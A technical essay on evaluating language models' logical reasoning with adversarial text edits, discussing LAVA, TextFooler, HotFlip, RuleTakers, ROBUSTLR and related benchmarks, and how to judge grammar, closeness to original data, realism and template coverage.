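A search can show that a failure exists, but finding none doesn't prove that there are none. Zhang and colleagues measured how much a search can miss by also testing every version of short film reviews with at most one character inserted and one replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard. One model had 77.0% accuracy on the original reviews and 51.0% under a HotFlip attack, but it classified only 24.4% of the reviews correctly in every version. Training on HotFlip's attacks made a second model much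 harder for HotFlip to fool but left most of the failures in place. Its accuracy was 70.4% under HotFlip, but it classified only 33.4% of the reviews correctly in every version.

By the same reasoning, LAVA's best-of-16 result means that at least 47% of the questions have some version that fools RoBERTa-large, and the true share could be much higher.

Random sampling also understates the weaknesses of more recent models. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 maths problems with blanks for names, objects and numbers. A beam search fills in the blanks to make each problem as hard as possible for a given model, judging difficulty by how far the model's internal activity departs from its activity on versions it answered correctly. With the same number of versions per problem, Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy fell by 2.2% under random sampling and 9.0% under beam search. Llama-3.2-3B's fell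 by 9.7% and 17.6%.

Those figures average over everything the search tried, including its early, easier versions. After six rounds, Llama-3.1-8B's median accuracy on the versions the search had kept was zero. Harder arithmetic probably explains some of this, since the search can choose awkward numbers, and many of the errors on moderately difficult versions were small calculation slips.

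## Checking grammar, closeness to the original data and realism

A perturbed text can be a poor test even if its answer has been recomputed correctly. If the text is garbled or unlike anything in the victim model's training data, the model's wrong answer may have nothing to do with reasoning. If nobody would write such a text, the failure may never matter in practice. Checking for these problems requires different tools, most of which are less reliable than they look.

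### Grammar and fluency

LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, combines thousands of hand-written rules with statistics on unusual sequences of words. Morris and colleagues ran it on texts from two synonym attacks. It found more errors in the edited version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of those from the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. Many were errors that people hardly ever make. Wrong verb forms, as in "i can't compares", appeared 25 times in the originals and 328 times in the edited texts.

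Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler rejected any edit that added an error LanguageTool could detect. It also required swapped words, and whole sentences, to be much closer in meaning to the originals. Across five datasets, the success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Switching off only the grammar check raised the success rates by 0.5 to 1.8 points, whereas removing the limit on word similarity raised them to between 53% and 87%. The checks overlap, so the grammar check might have mattered more on its own. Still, most of TextFooler's success evidently came from substituting words that were not close synonyms.

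A grammar checker also misses errors that readers notice. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the edited texts, but readers who saw each text beside its original thought the edits had added errors to 40.6%.

Perplexity gives every text a score, so it can pick up awkwardness that breaks no grammar rule. But it measures how unexpected the words are, so a rare name can raise the score even when the sentence is fine, and repetition tends to lower it. The score also depends on which language model computes it. A model of ordinary English would probably give even the original RuleTakers texts a high perplexity, so a tester should look at how much an edit changes the perplexity rather than at the score itself. NatLogAttack's "on trampoline" sentence shows that unnatural text can pass a perplexity filter.

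The remaining option is to ask people. For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, 378 people judged short reviews, some of them altered by one of nine word-replacement attacks:

| | Original texts | Attacked texts |
|---|---|---|
| Readers chose the recorded label (positive or negative) | 88.8% | 71.9% |
| Readers thought a computer had altered the text | 21.4% | 60.3% |

The attacks whose texts read best were not the most valid. BAE and CLARE, which use a language model to suggest words that fit the sentence, added the fewest grammatical errors in readers' judgment and were among the three least suspicious attacks. But readers chose the recorded label for only 55.4% of the texts these two attacks produced, barely better than guessing. A word can fit a sentence and still reverse its meaning, as when "terrible" replaces "wonderful".

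The study also concludes that grammatical errors do not make readers more suspicious, probably because the analysis reversed the answers to one question. The questionnaire asked whether the text respects the rules of grammar, so "yes" should mean that the reader saw no errors, but the analysis seems to count "yes" as an error. That would explain why BERTAttack has the fewest reported errors when readers see its texts alone but the most added errors when they also see the originals, while CLARE shows the opposite pattern. If "yes" means no errors, grammatical errors do make readers more suspicious, since readers suspected 73.0% of the texts they found ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they found grammatical.

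*Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) replaced the yes-or-no question about computer alteration with a scale from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text unaltered) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Original film reviews averaged 2.05, and versions from four attacks averaged 2.42. Readers suspected 27% of the attacked texts and 17% of the originals if only scores of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, or 71% and 61% if every score above 1 counts. Tonni and colleagues note that the second cut-off, which gives 69% for all texts together, brings their results closer to the 60.3% in the earlier study. But the 60.3% covers only attacked texts, and the earlier readers suspected far fewer of the originals, so the two studies don't really agree. The gap between attacked and original texts was 39 points in the earlier study and 10 points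 in the 2025 study at either cut-off.

The studies also rank the attacks differently. TextFooler's texts looked more suspicious than BAE's in the earlier study and less suspicious in the later one, and Tonni and colleagues are not sure why. Individual raters often disagree too. Of 315 texts rated by three people each, only 43 got the same score from all three. Automatic scores can't replace human ratings, because none of the eleven measures Tonni and colleagues used to compare edited texts with their originals had a correlation with human suspicion stronger than 0.14. A tester who wants human ratings therefore needs several readers per text, and has to include unedited texts so that the suspicion rate for edited texts can be compared with the rate for originals.

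Gaskell and colleagues did none of this for LAVA. They rely on the templates to keep the text grammatical and fluent. This is mostly justified for grammar but less convincing for fluency. For example, "If Fiona is round and Charlie is furry then Dave is big" is grammatical but odd.

The omission probably did little harm, because the dataset was full of peculiar sentences before LAVA edited it, and LAVA's texts, unlike phishing emails, don't have to fool a human reader. Running a grammar checker on a few hundred pairs of original and edited texts would still have taken little effort, and could have caught bugs in the template code. A more serious problem is that a text can be strange as a whole even if every sentence in it is fine.

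### Closeness to the original data

The published attack on Dave turns a context of seven facts and six rules into one fact and nine rules. The result would pass a grammar check, but it is very unusual for this dataset. Clark and colleagues' generator picks between 1 and 16 facts and between 1 and 8 rules (or 9, since their description gives both figures). If it picks each number evenly, fewer than one context in a hundred will have one fact and nine rules.

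The generator would then have discarded this context. For a dataset with questions up to depth three, it keeps a context only if at least one conclusion takes three steps to reach. Dave's original context passes the equivalent test for depth five, because the rules show that Fiona, who is round, is also red, smart, furry, nice and finally big. After the attack, the rules yield no conclusions. A victim model trained on this dataset has probably never seen a context in which no rule applies.

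Gaskell and colleagues measured closeness by sentence overlap, using a standard score called F1:

> F1 = 2 × (sentences in both texts) / (sentences in the original + sentences in the edited text)

The attack on Dave keeps seven sentences of the context, which had 13 sentences before the attack and 10 after, so the overlap is (2 × 7)/(13 + 10), or 61%. The table gives the averages for attacks on RoBERTa-large, with the success rates for comparison.

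| Attack | Sentence overlap | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 94.5% | 21.5% |
| TextFooler | 88.9% | 10.1% |
| LAVA without equivalence substitution | 80.3% | 10.9% |
| LAVA without sentence elimination | 74.3% | 10.0% |
| LAVA without question flipping | 68.4% | 25.1% |
| LAVA | 67.6% | 28.6% |
| Random selection of LAVA's edits | 66.9% | 10.4% |

In early experiments, LAVA could easily reach a high success rate by changing most of the context, but Gaskell and colleagues couldn't then tell whether the victim model failed because it reasoned poorly or because the input was unfamiliar. They therefore capped deletions and substitutions. Higher caps raised the success rate but reduced overlap with the original data. The researchers chose three of each as the best compromise, by judgement rather than calculation. The attack makes 2.3 substitutions on average, so it doesn't always use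 its full allowance.

A fixed cap on edits lets a much larger share of a short context change than of a long one. Three deletions and three substitutions can affect every sentence in a context of six, six of Dave's 13 sentences, or six of the 25 in the largest contexts. A cap on the share of sentences edited would be more consistent across context lengths.

Overlap also doesn't reflect which sentences have changed. Deleting three of Dave's seven facts gives the same 87% overlap as deleting three of the six rules. Unfamiliarity could also still be a reason for LAVA's higher success rate, even though random selection changes about as much text. The selector is rewarded whenever the victim model makes an error, so it may have learned which edits make a text most unfamiliar.

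### Why counts of facts and rules matter

If a model really followed the rules, the number of rules would not affect its answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, showed that a model can get nearly every question right and still depend on features like this. They used a simplified task with one person, no negation and rigid wording, so language could not be the difficulty. They also hand-constructed BERT parameters that solve these problems perfectly up to depth ten, so a lack of capacity could not explain failure either.

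They then generated training data in two ways. The "rules first" method picks random facts and rules and works out which statements follow. The "answers first" method randomly sets which statements will be true, then picks facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any problem in the task, but each produces some kinds more often than others. The table gives BERT's accuracy by question depth.

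| Training data | Test data | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Training on both kinds of data did not solve the problem. The resulting model scored 95.6% on new depth-six questions of the same kinds, but 55.2% on questions generated after Zhang and colleagues adjusted the answers-first method to allow more alternative proofs.

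Their explanation is that simple counts predict the answer. The more rules a context has, the more statements follow from it. In the rules-first data, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. Adding facts has the same effect. Among problems with 15 facts, 58 rules and a particular average rule length, 99.1% of the answers were "true".

To check whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a version of the rules-first data in which this number did not predict the answer, at least up to 80 rules. At depth six, the original model's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on the balanced data. A model trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on the answers-first problems, compared with 57.3% for the original model. So BERT did use the count, but removing this clue closed only a small part of the gap. Removing several clues at once quickly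 takes much more computation, because the generator has to discard nearly everything it produces. Balancing even one combination of the three counts would take at least 56 times as many samples.

This shortcut should not work on RuleTakers, because Clark and colleagues gave each context equal numbers of true and false answers, but a related one might. In a context of depth five, their procedure picks one true statement at each depth from zero to five, and the five deepest are all conclusions of rules. It also picks about six unproven statements to use unchanged, with the answer "false", and only half of these match a rule's conclusion. So a query without "not" that matches a rule's conclusion is true in roughly five cases out of eight. A victim that had learned this pattern would favour "true" whenever it saw such a rule, and LAVA's equivalence substitution adds rules of that kind. In the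 attack on Dave, the victim wrongly answered "true" after LAVA had inserted a rule with the conclusion "Dave is big".

Zhang and colleagues would count a failure on unfamiliar text against the victim. They argue that the correct way to reason is the same however a problem was generated, so a model that fails on one kind of data has not learned it. On that view, LAVA's successes show that RoBERTa does not reason reliably, even if the edited contexts are odd. They are much weaker evidence for any specific diagnosis, such as that the victim stops its search too early or struggles with an extra step, unless the tester knows that the text was not also unusual in some other way.

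### Testing for a shift

The simplest test is to tabulate, for both the original and the edited texts, the number of facts, the number of rules, the number of conditions per rule, the number of people named in each rule and the depth of the deepest conclusion. Such a table would have shown that no rule in the original contexts without relations names more than one person, whereas each of the three new rules in the attack on Dave names three.

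If the counts differ, the tester can check whether that difference causes the victim's failures. With its depth filter off, the generator can produce unedited contexts with one fact and nine rules. If the victim fails on these as often as on the attacked texts, the unusual counts are a more likely cause than the edits. The tester can also hold the counts steady, for example by adding a harmless fact whenever the attack deletes one. Neither control is complete, since other clues remain in Zhang and colleagues' data even after one count is balanced.

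A classifier can look for differences between original and perturbed texts that the tester did not think to count. Morris and colleagues suggested training a model to tell the two apart, and Gupta and colleagues did so as a defence against attacks. They trained BERT on original texts and TextFooler's versions of them, then tested it on five attacks. It wrongly flagged 6.6% of the original texts in MNLI and 0.8% of those in AGNews. On MNLI, it caught 40–84% of the successful, label-preserving texts from attacks it had not been trained on, except for BAE's, which it caught less often.

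When Gupta and colleagues excluded texts that the classifier caught or whose correct label had changed, TextFooler's success rate against GPT2-XL on MNLI fell from 94.9% to 6%. The rate for DeepWordBug, which alters characters and was not part of the classifier's training, still fell by 51.5 points on MNLI.

A tester can use the classifier to measure how easily edited texts can be told apart from originals. It should be trained on some contexts and their edited versions, then tested on different contexts, with equal numbers of original and edited texts. Accuracy near 50% means that this classifier found no difference, though a stronger one might. High accuracy is harder to interpret. A classifier could probably spot many of LAVA's attacks just by looking for rules that name several people, but this would not prove that such rules caused the victim model's errors. The tester can also check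 the attacked texts that the classifier mistakes for originals. If the victim model fails on those nearly as often as on the rest, unfamiliarity is a less likely explanation for its errors.

### Realism

Passing all these tests would show only that an attacked text resembles the original data, which may itself be unlike anything people write. For example, RuleTakers contexts use three basic sentence patterns for rules and at most 20 names of people and animals.

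Clark and colleagues used ParaRules, the reworded version of their dataset, to measure how much this matters. Crowdworkers creatively rephrased either all the facts about one person or a single rule. "Alan is blue. Alan is rough. Alan is young." might become "Alan is on the young side, but rough. He often feels rather blue." A program checked that each rewording mentioned the right attributes and no others. It then replaced the person's name with a blank and assembled new contexts from randomly chosen rewordings, giving 40,000 questions on about 2,000 contexts.

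The table shows accuracy on the ParaRules test questions, whose rewordings did not appear in training. One model trained only on artificially worded questions, up to depth five. The other trained on artificially worded questions up to depth three and on other ParaRules questions.

| Depth | Trained on artificial wording only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.8% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 99.3% |
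| 2 | 48.6% | 98.2% |
| 3 | 26.6% | 96.7% |
| 4 | 25.4% | 90.1% |
| All questions | 66.6% | 98.8% |

The first model had scored 99.2% on artificial text, but its error rate was 33.4% on text reworded by people who were not trying to fool it. That is higher than LAVA's 28.6% success rate against a similar model. Accuracy falls with depth partly because one misread sentence can break a chain of reasoning. Most of the deeper questions are about statements that do follow, so the scores well below 50% suggest that the model answers "false" when it cannot find a proof.

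The second column is more encouraging, as the model did well on new rewordings after training on similar ones. But ParaRules is still far from ordinary writing. It has no negation and no relations between people, and although humans wrote the sentences, a program chose which to combine. Clark and colleagues say that it tests only robustness to paraphrasing.

Rewording also weakens the guarantee that the recorded answer is correct. Someone who "often feels rather blue" is sad, but in the underlying logic blue is an attribute like any other. Clark and colleagues admit that, strictly speaking, it is unjustified to conclude that Charlie is green because he has green teeth. Some of the first model's "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings of the English.

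Zhang and colleagues list further limits of their artificial data. The contexts are small, and a rule can have only one variable, so the language cannot express that the father of someone's father is their grandfather. It also cannot handle statements such as "Most birds fly", whose logical form is unclear. The generator may also leave out some types of problem, which would give a model trained on its output blind spots that a test from the same generator cannot reveal. They also warn that natural-language problems that require background knowledge as well may contain even stronger statistical clues than the artificial ones, so realistic data does not force a model to reason either.

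The main argument for artificial text is that it isolates one skill. Clark and colleagues compare their task with QuaRTz, a dataset with more natural questions. One of its rules is that sunscreen with a higher SPF protects the skin for longer. The question is whether Billy or Lucy will be better protected, given that Lucy's sunscreen has the higher SPF. A model can answer correctly from what it learned about sunscreen in training, without using the rule. It can also get such questions wrong because it misinterprets the wording. A model can't have learned in training whether the round people in an artificial text are red, so it has to use the context. Zhang and colleagues could draw firm conclusions from BERT's failures only because they had removed the variety of language that could otherwise have explained those failures.

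Artificial text also offers some protection against *contamination*, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. The RuleTakers questions have been public since 2020, so a current model may well have been trained on them, but a generator can produce new ones in seconds. New questions prevent a model from repeating memorised answers, but the model can still learn patterns specific to the generator. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, BERT had not been trained on any of the test problems, yet it did far better on those from the generator that produced its training problems than on the others.

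How much realism a test needs depends on its purpose. For someone studying whether a model can chain rules together, natural wording adds little and makes the correct answers less certain. A company that wants a model to apply its refund policy needs to test it on policies and complaints that people actually wrote. When both questions matter, the tester can write the same logical problems in artificial and human wording and compare the results problem by problem. If the model fails on both versions, the wording is unlikely to be the main cause. If it fails only on the human version, the tester should first check that the rewording kept the meaning, and then suspect that the model misread the problem rather than made a logical error.

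## Measuring what a fixed template set cannot reach

A template-based attack can use valid, grammatical and realistic texts and still miss most of a model's weaknesses, because it finds only the failures that its templates can trigger. A low success rate is therefore hard to interpret without some idea of what the template set leaves out.

### Worst-case failure and coverage

For a question x and a template set T, let R(x, T) be the reachable set. The worst-case failure rate is

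> W(T) = the share of questions x for which the victim gets at least one text in R(x, T) wrong

where "wrong" means wrong by the recomputed answer for that text. In their work on string edits such as typos, Zhang and colleagues use the reverse of this measure, exhaustive accuracy, which is the share of texts that a model classifies correctly in every version. Their edits are supposed to leave the correct answer unchanged, so they don't need to recompute it.

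Adding a template can raise W(T) but never lower it. If a larger set T′ contains every template in T and allows at least as many edits, every text in R(x, T) is also in R(x, T′), including any that fooled the victim. A search cannot find failures that aren't there, so if all its attacks are valid, its success rate S is at most W(T):

> S ≤ W(T) ≤ W(T′)

The success rate S can fall when the template set grows. Suppose an attack picks one of ten edits at random, and two of them fool the victim model. The attack succeeds 20% of the time. Adding ten edits that never fool the victim lowers the rate to 10%, although the victim is as vulnerable as before.

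*Coverage* is the share of the model's failures that lie within the reachable set, and W(T) doesn't measure it. A model that fails somewhere in the reachable set on half of the questions may have few or many failures outside that set. Nobody has a complete list of a model's failures, so a tester has to estimate coverage from a sample of failures found by other means, and the estimate depends heavily on where the sample comes from.

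Clark and colleagues' experiments show how heavily a template set's coverage depends on which failures are counted. When they deleted a sentence that the proof needed, their model kept its old answer in 19% of cases. LAVA can make all of those deletions, so it covers 100% of these failures. Their model also got 33.4% of the questions wrong in ParaRules, where crowdworkers had reworded the sentences. LAVA covers none of those failures because it has no template that rewords anything.

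### Three explanations for a low success rate

A low success rate can mean that the model is robust, that the search is weak or that the template set is narrow. Two further experiments help to separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Result of searching harder with the same templates | Result of trying new kinds of edit |
|---|---|---|
| Robust model | Few new failures | Few new failures |
| Weak search | Many new failures | Depends on the edits |
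| Narrow template set | Few new failures | Many new failures |

The simplest way to search harder is to make more attempts per question. LAVA found far more failures with 16 attempts than with one, so its one-attempt search certainly missed some.

On small contexts, the tester can try every version instead of searching. If each new rule has one condition, a context with three facts and two rules has only 488 versions under LAVA's limits, including the original. The tester can then measure how much the search misses by comparing the true W(T) on a few hundred such contexts with the search's success rate on them. The gap may be larger on long contexts, which have far more versions.

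An upper bound on W(T) would also show whether the search was the problem. Zhang and colleagues describe *abstraction*, which replaces the reachable set with a larger but simpler one and calculates the highest loss the model could have on that set. If that loss is low, no search could have found a high one. But their version handles only edits that keep the text the same length, so it can't handle sentence deletion.

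No experiment can establish the first explanation completely, because there is always another kind of edit to try.

### What LAVA's results say about its own limits

Gaskell and colleagues measured success rates with one template removed. Removing a template shrinks the reachable set, so these rates give some idea of how much the size of the set matters. They also allow a rough estimate of how many successes need both elimination and substitution. If the selector searched equally well each time, LAVA could succeed without one or the other of these two templates on at most 10.0 + 10.9 = 20.9% of the questions. With all three templates it succeeds on 28.6%, so at least 7.7% of the questions would require an attack that combines elimination and substitution, which a tester who tried each template separately would miss.

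Removing either of these important templates lowered LAVA's success rate about as much as replacing its trained selector with random selection, which succeeded 10.4% of the time with all three templates. There is little sign that three templates were enough, but this result doesn't prove that a fourth would help.

How useful a template is also depends on the model being attacked. Flipping adds little against models trained on negated queries, but it would probably find far more failures in the general-purpose models that Yoon and colleagues tested.

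**Questions that LAVA never wins.** Gaskell and colleagues also broke down the success rate by proof length, the number of sentences from the context that the proof uses:

| Proof length | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 19.3% |
| 2 | 30.0% |
| 3 or more | 47.4% |

The LAVA paper attributes the rise to harder questions being easier to attack. The rise may also occur because longer proofs give LAVA more sentences whose deletion could change the correct answer, so the reachable set contains more useful attacks.

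In the 20% of questions with a proof length of zero, the query matches no fact and no rule's conclusion. For example, the query might be "Anne is tall" in a context that never states or implies that anyone is tall. LAVA can still edit these contexts, but none of its edits bears on the query. Deleting sentences cannot make "Anne is tall" provable. Substitution builds rules only from facts already in the context, so it cannot create a rule with the query as a condition, which was one of LAVA's most effective edits on other questions.

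On the remaining 80% of questions, where the templates apply, LAVA's success rate is 28.6/0.8, or about 36%. That is the better figure for judging the victim model on those questions.

The template set probably kept the success rate at zero, although the victim could still be robust on these questions. A new template could add "If Bob is tall then Anne is tall" to a context where nothing shows that Bob is tall. The correct answer would still be "false", but Clark and colleagues' circuit problems showed that models with similar training to LAVA's victims can fail on such queries.

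Gaskell and colleagues noticed that the victim model often mishandled rules with variables such as "someone". It had trouble distinguishing "if someone is happy then they like John" from "if someone is happy then Anne likes John". If Bob is the only happy person, the first rule implies that Bob likes John, and the second implies that Anne does. The model also failed on rules that mix names and variables, as in the earlier example about Anne, John and Beth.

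LAVA can exploit this weakness only when the original context happens to contain a suitable rule. It can delete that rule or change the facts around it, but it can't write a new rule about "someone" or alter an existing one. Gaskell and colleagues don't report how common these failures are. A tester could find out by writing a hundred pairs of contexts that differ only in whether the rule contains "they like John" or "Anne likes John".

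### Editing the inside of a rule

Sanyal, Liao and Ren (2022), in *ROBUSTLR*, made edits of a kind that LAVA lacks. They started with small artificial contexts such as this one:

> Charlie is tall. Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall.

"Erin is kind" is true here. Changing the condition to "if Charlie is tall and round" makes the answer "unknown", because the task uses the open-world assumption, while changing it to "if Charlie is tall or round" keeps the answer "true". These *contrast* edits make small changes to a rule that the proof depends on, and they often change the correct answer. A third group of contrast edits uses "not".

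The benchmark also has three rewrites that preserve the answer. *Contraposition* turns the rule into "If Erin is not kind, then Charlie is not tall." The other two, which Sanyal and colleagues call *distributive*, merge two rules that share a condition or a conclusion.

The models had already been trained on similar data containing "and", "or" and "not". The scores below are weighted F1, which combines the scores for the three possible answers and has a maximum of 1. Each contrast score covers the original contexts as well as the edited ones. Three graduate students supplied the human scores, on 30 contexts of each kind.

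| Test | RoBERTa-large | T5-large | T5-3B | T5-11B | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions without edits | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.94 | – |
| Contrast edits with "and" | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Contrast edits with "or" | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Contrast edits with "not" | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Contraposition | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
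| Merging rules with the same condition | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Merging rules with the same conclusion | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

(Another table in the paper gives RoBERTa-large only 0.40 on contraposition.)

Near-perfect scores on unedited questions fell to averages of 0.46–0.61 on the contrast edits. With "and", four of the seven contexts in each group have the answer "unknown", so a model that always gave this answer would score 0.42, about the same as RoBERTa-large and better than T5-large.

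One of Sanyal and colleagues' own experiments casts doubt on their conclusion that negation is the hardest operator to learn. They removed "unknown" questions from both the training and test data and retrained RoBERTa-large. Its scores rose to 0.83 with "and", 0.77 with "or" and 0.90 with "not", so negation went from the lowest score to the highest. Much of the original difficulty seems to lie in recognising when nothing follows. Contraposition was still the hardest of the three rewrites, at 0.72.

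A tester could add the "and" edit to LAVA and stay within the RuleTakers language, which allows several conditions in a rule. This would probably expose new failures, though Sanyal and colleagues' models were trained on a somewhat different task. The "or" edit and both kinds of merging would produce sentences that the RuleTakers grammar doesn't allow.

Contraposition causes a different problem under the closed-world assumption: the rewritten rule can no longer be used to conclude that Erin is kind. Because nothing shows that she is kind, the rule also implies that Charlie is not tall, which contradicts the stated fact. A rewrite that preserves a rule's meaning in one benchmark can therefore seriously change it in another, so a tester who borrows templates to widen a set has to check them against the new task's convention.

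### Edits that preserve the answer and edits that change it

A template set that contains only answer-preserving edits has a systematic blind spot. It cannot catch a model that ignores the edited sentence altogether.

*Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo, 2025) tested two kinds of edit on the same logic questions. Adding irrelevant sentences to the start of the context left the average accuracy of seven models at 73–74%, but inserting a single "not" that reversed the correct answer lowered it by 12–13 points. A tester who tried only the irrelevant sentences would have concluded that these models were robust.

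Some of this drop may come from the change in the balance of answers. About two thirds of the original questions had the answer "no", while the negated set was balanced, so a model that leaned towards "no" would have lost accuracy anyway. The results also depend on the system being attacked. When the same models translated each question into logic for a theorem prover, irrelevant sentences did reduce accuracy, by 4–11 points, partly because the models tried to translate those sentences too.

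*Conflict-Aware Fusion* has an even sharper contrast between types of edit. All its problems vary one pattern. In the basic version, Anne is green or blue, and six rules imply that she is also cold, rough, young and nice. The edits delete a redundant rule, delete an essential rule, add a fact that contradicts the others, or rewrite rules in an equivalent form. A model gets credit for a problem only if it answers every query about it correctly.

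| Edit | BERT | Qwen2 | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a redundant rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an essential rule | 29.5% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Add a contradiction | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One type of rewrite (six tested) | 99–100% | 95–100% | 100% |
| Two to five types of rewrite together | 100% | 64.5% | 99.3% |

The models' high scores on equivalent rewrites, which the paper describes as stability, are weak evidence that the models understood the rewrites. A model that had memorised the usual answers to this pattern and ignored the rules would also get full marks for the rewrites and the redundant deletions. It would then fail when an essential rule was missing, as all three models usually did.

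Single rewrites are not always this harmless. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) applied three of the same types of rewrite to problems from a different generator, and even advanced models became much less accurate. One of these rewrites turns "if P then Q" into "not P or Q".

The zeros for contradictions depend on the debatable convention that every query is false once the premises conflict. GPT-4o gave the expected answer to 56.0% of the individual questions with contradictions. This figure is not directly comparable with the zeros, which require every answer about a problem to be correct, and GPT-4o scored only 78.9% on the unedited version. Its written reasoning is more informative, because it often included a statement of the conflict but then continued without taking it into account.

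The limit on edits per question matters as well as the list of templates. No single type of rewrite reduced Qwen2's accuracy by more than 5 points, but combinations reduced it by more than 35. A template set that allows one edit per question would have missed the larger drop.

A model's score on a narrow template set can even rise while the model gets worse at handling other edits. In one stage of the paper's training method, a version of Qwen2 learned to respond in the same way to equivalent rules. Its accuracy on combined rewrites rose from 63.5% to 99.3%, but its accuracy fell from 100% to 59.0% when an essential rule was missing and from 100% to 34.4% on contradictions. The model had become less sensitive to changes in the rules in general, including the ones that mattered. A further training stage, which rewarded correct answers on all the types of edit, recovered most of the lost accuracy.

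### The same template with different settings

Two testers can use the same template and still produce different texts. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on chains of comparisons, such as which of two events comes first. Its template reverses some of them, so "A is before B" becomes "B is after A".

The released version of the test usually reverses comparisons at the end of the chain. An alternative version uses the same problems and reverses the same number of comparisons in each, but at random points along the chain. GPT-5's accuracy on before/after problems was 90.5% on the released version and 82.8% on the alternative. The alternative was harder in 43 of the 50 combinations of model and vocabulary, though often only slightly.

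Both versions would have the same entry in a list of templates, so to know what a test covers, a reader also needs to know how the program chose where to apply each template.

### When failures outside the set are not real

Free rewriting can reach texts that no template produces, but some of the resulting failures turn out to be mistakes in the test. Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, present a method called Logifus, which restates questions in a more convoluted way without, in principle, changing the answer. They used it to build LogiQAte, a benchmark of 1,108 questions in four categories:

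- **Logic:** GPT-4o restates the premises, using at least four logical transformations on each. The prompt asks it to hide the reasoning path as deeply as possible.
- **Family relations:** a direct term becomes a roundabout one. "Father", for instance, becomes "great-grandfather's only grandson".
- **Number series:** a program replaces digits with planet names or codes, and the question supplies the key.
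- **Directions:** the route gains detours that cancel out, such as 6 km north and later 6 km south.

The table gives accuracy before and after the edit, measured without worked examples in the prompt. The results for family relations are for the more indirect of two versions.

| Category | GPT-5 | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 98% → 56% | 92% → 68% | 86% → 74% |
| Family relations | 52% → 45% | 69% → 41% | 57% → 27% |
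| Number series | 77% → 60% | 60% → 57% | 24% → 4% |
| Directions | 64% → 44% | 62% → 45% | 29% → 14% |

The models' ranking depends on the edit. GPT-4o scores 18 points higher than GPT-5 on the rewritten logic questions and 30 points lower on the rewritten directions.

Oddly, GPT-5 does much worse than GPT-4o on logic, and the published examples suggest a reason. In one, the original premise is that any game with more than a million sales enters the Top 10. The rewritten premise makes a million sales "a necessity" for a game not to be excluded, so a game needs a million sales to get in but may still be left out after reaching it. GPT-5 answered that the sales figure no longer guaranteed the *Legend of Zelda* a place in the Top 10. Borah and colleagues count this answer as an error, but it is correct under the new premise.

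The paper prints one GPT-5 failure from each category, and two of the other three have similar problems. In the family question, the replacement for "grandfather" describes the speaker's father, so the recorded answer, "brother", is wrong. In the directions question, the rewritten text omits that the two walkers set off in opposite directions. Only the number series failure is clearly GPT-5's own, since it worked out that the missing number was 31 and then answered 141.

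Four examples cannot give an error rate for the whole benchmark, and Borah and colleagues had two people check every question and used a theorem prover on the logic questions. But the faults are serious enough that the 42-point drop on logic is not a reliable measure of GPT-5's reasoning. A model that reads a garbled premise carefully may score lower than one that guesses the intended meaning. The number-series edits are more trustworthy because a fixed program makes them, though they test decoding as well as pattern finding.

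### A coverage report

A tester can publish the limits of a template set alongside its success rate. A useful coverage report would include:

1. **Applicability.** For each template, the share of inputs it can rewrite and the share where the edit can affect the answer or its proof.
2. **Success by template.** The success rate for each template alone, each combination, and the full set, with the same number of attempts for each.
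3. **Search effort.** How the success rate changes with more attempts, and how it compares with W(T) on contexts small enough to try every version.
4. **Known gaps.** Kinds of failure that the tester has seen but the templates cannot produce.
5. **Outside failures.** A sample of valid failures found by other means, and the share of them that lie in the reachable set.

For LAVA's attack on RoBERTa-large, the published results fill in about half of this:

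| Entry | LAVA |
|---|---|
| Inputs the templates can rewrite | All |
| Inputs where an edit to the context bears on the query | About 80% |
| Success with one template | Not reported |
| Success with two templates | 10.0%, 10.9% and 25.1% |
| Success with all three | 28.6% |
| Success with all three and 16 attempts | 47% or 49% |
| W(T) on small contexts | Not reported |
| Known gaps | New rules about "someone"; rules that mix names and variables |
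| Outside failures | Not reported |

Gaps in a template set are easier to spot if the tester sorts the templates by the part of the problem they change. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups 20 answer-preserving rewrites by whether they change formulas, symbols, premises or the conclusion. The six models it tested on 3,091 pairs of original and rewritten problems were most sensitive to changes in the symbols and the conclusion. A similar grouping for LAVA would have an empty category for edits inside a rule, where *ROBUSTLR* found many of its failures.

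The outside failures take the most work. They can come from another benchmark's edits, people who try to write difficult questions, or real users' complaints. The tester should check that each one is valid, because questions like the one about the *Legend of Zelda* would make the template set look narrower than it is. The tester should also report each source separately, since LAVA's coverage of Clark and colleagues' failures could range from 0% to 100% depending on how many of each kind the sample contains.

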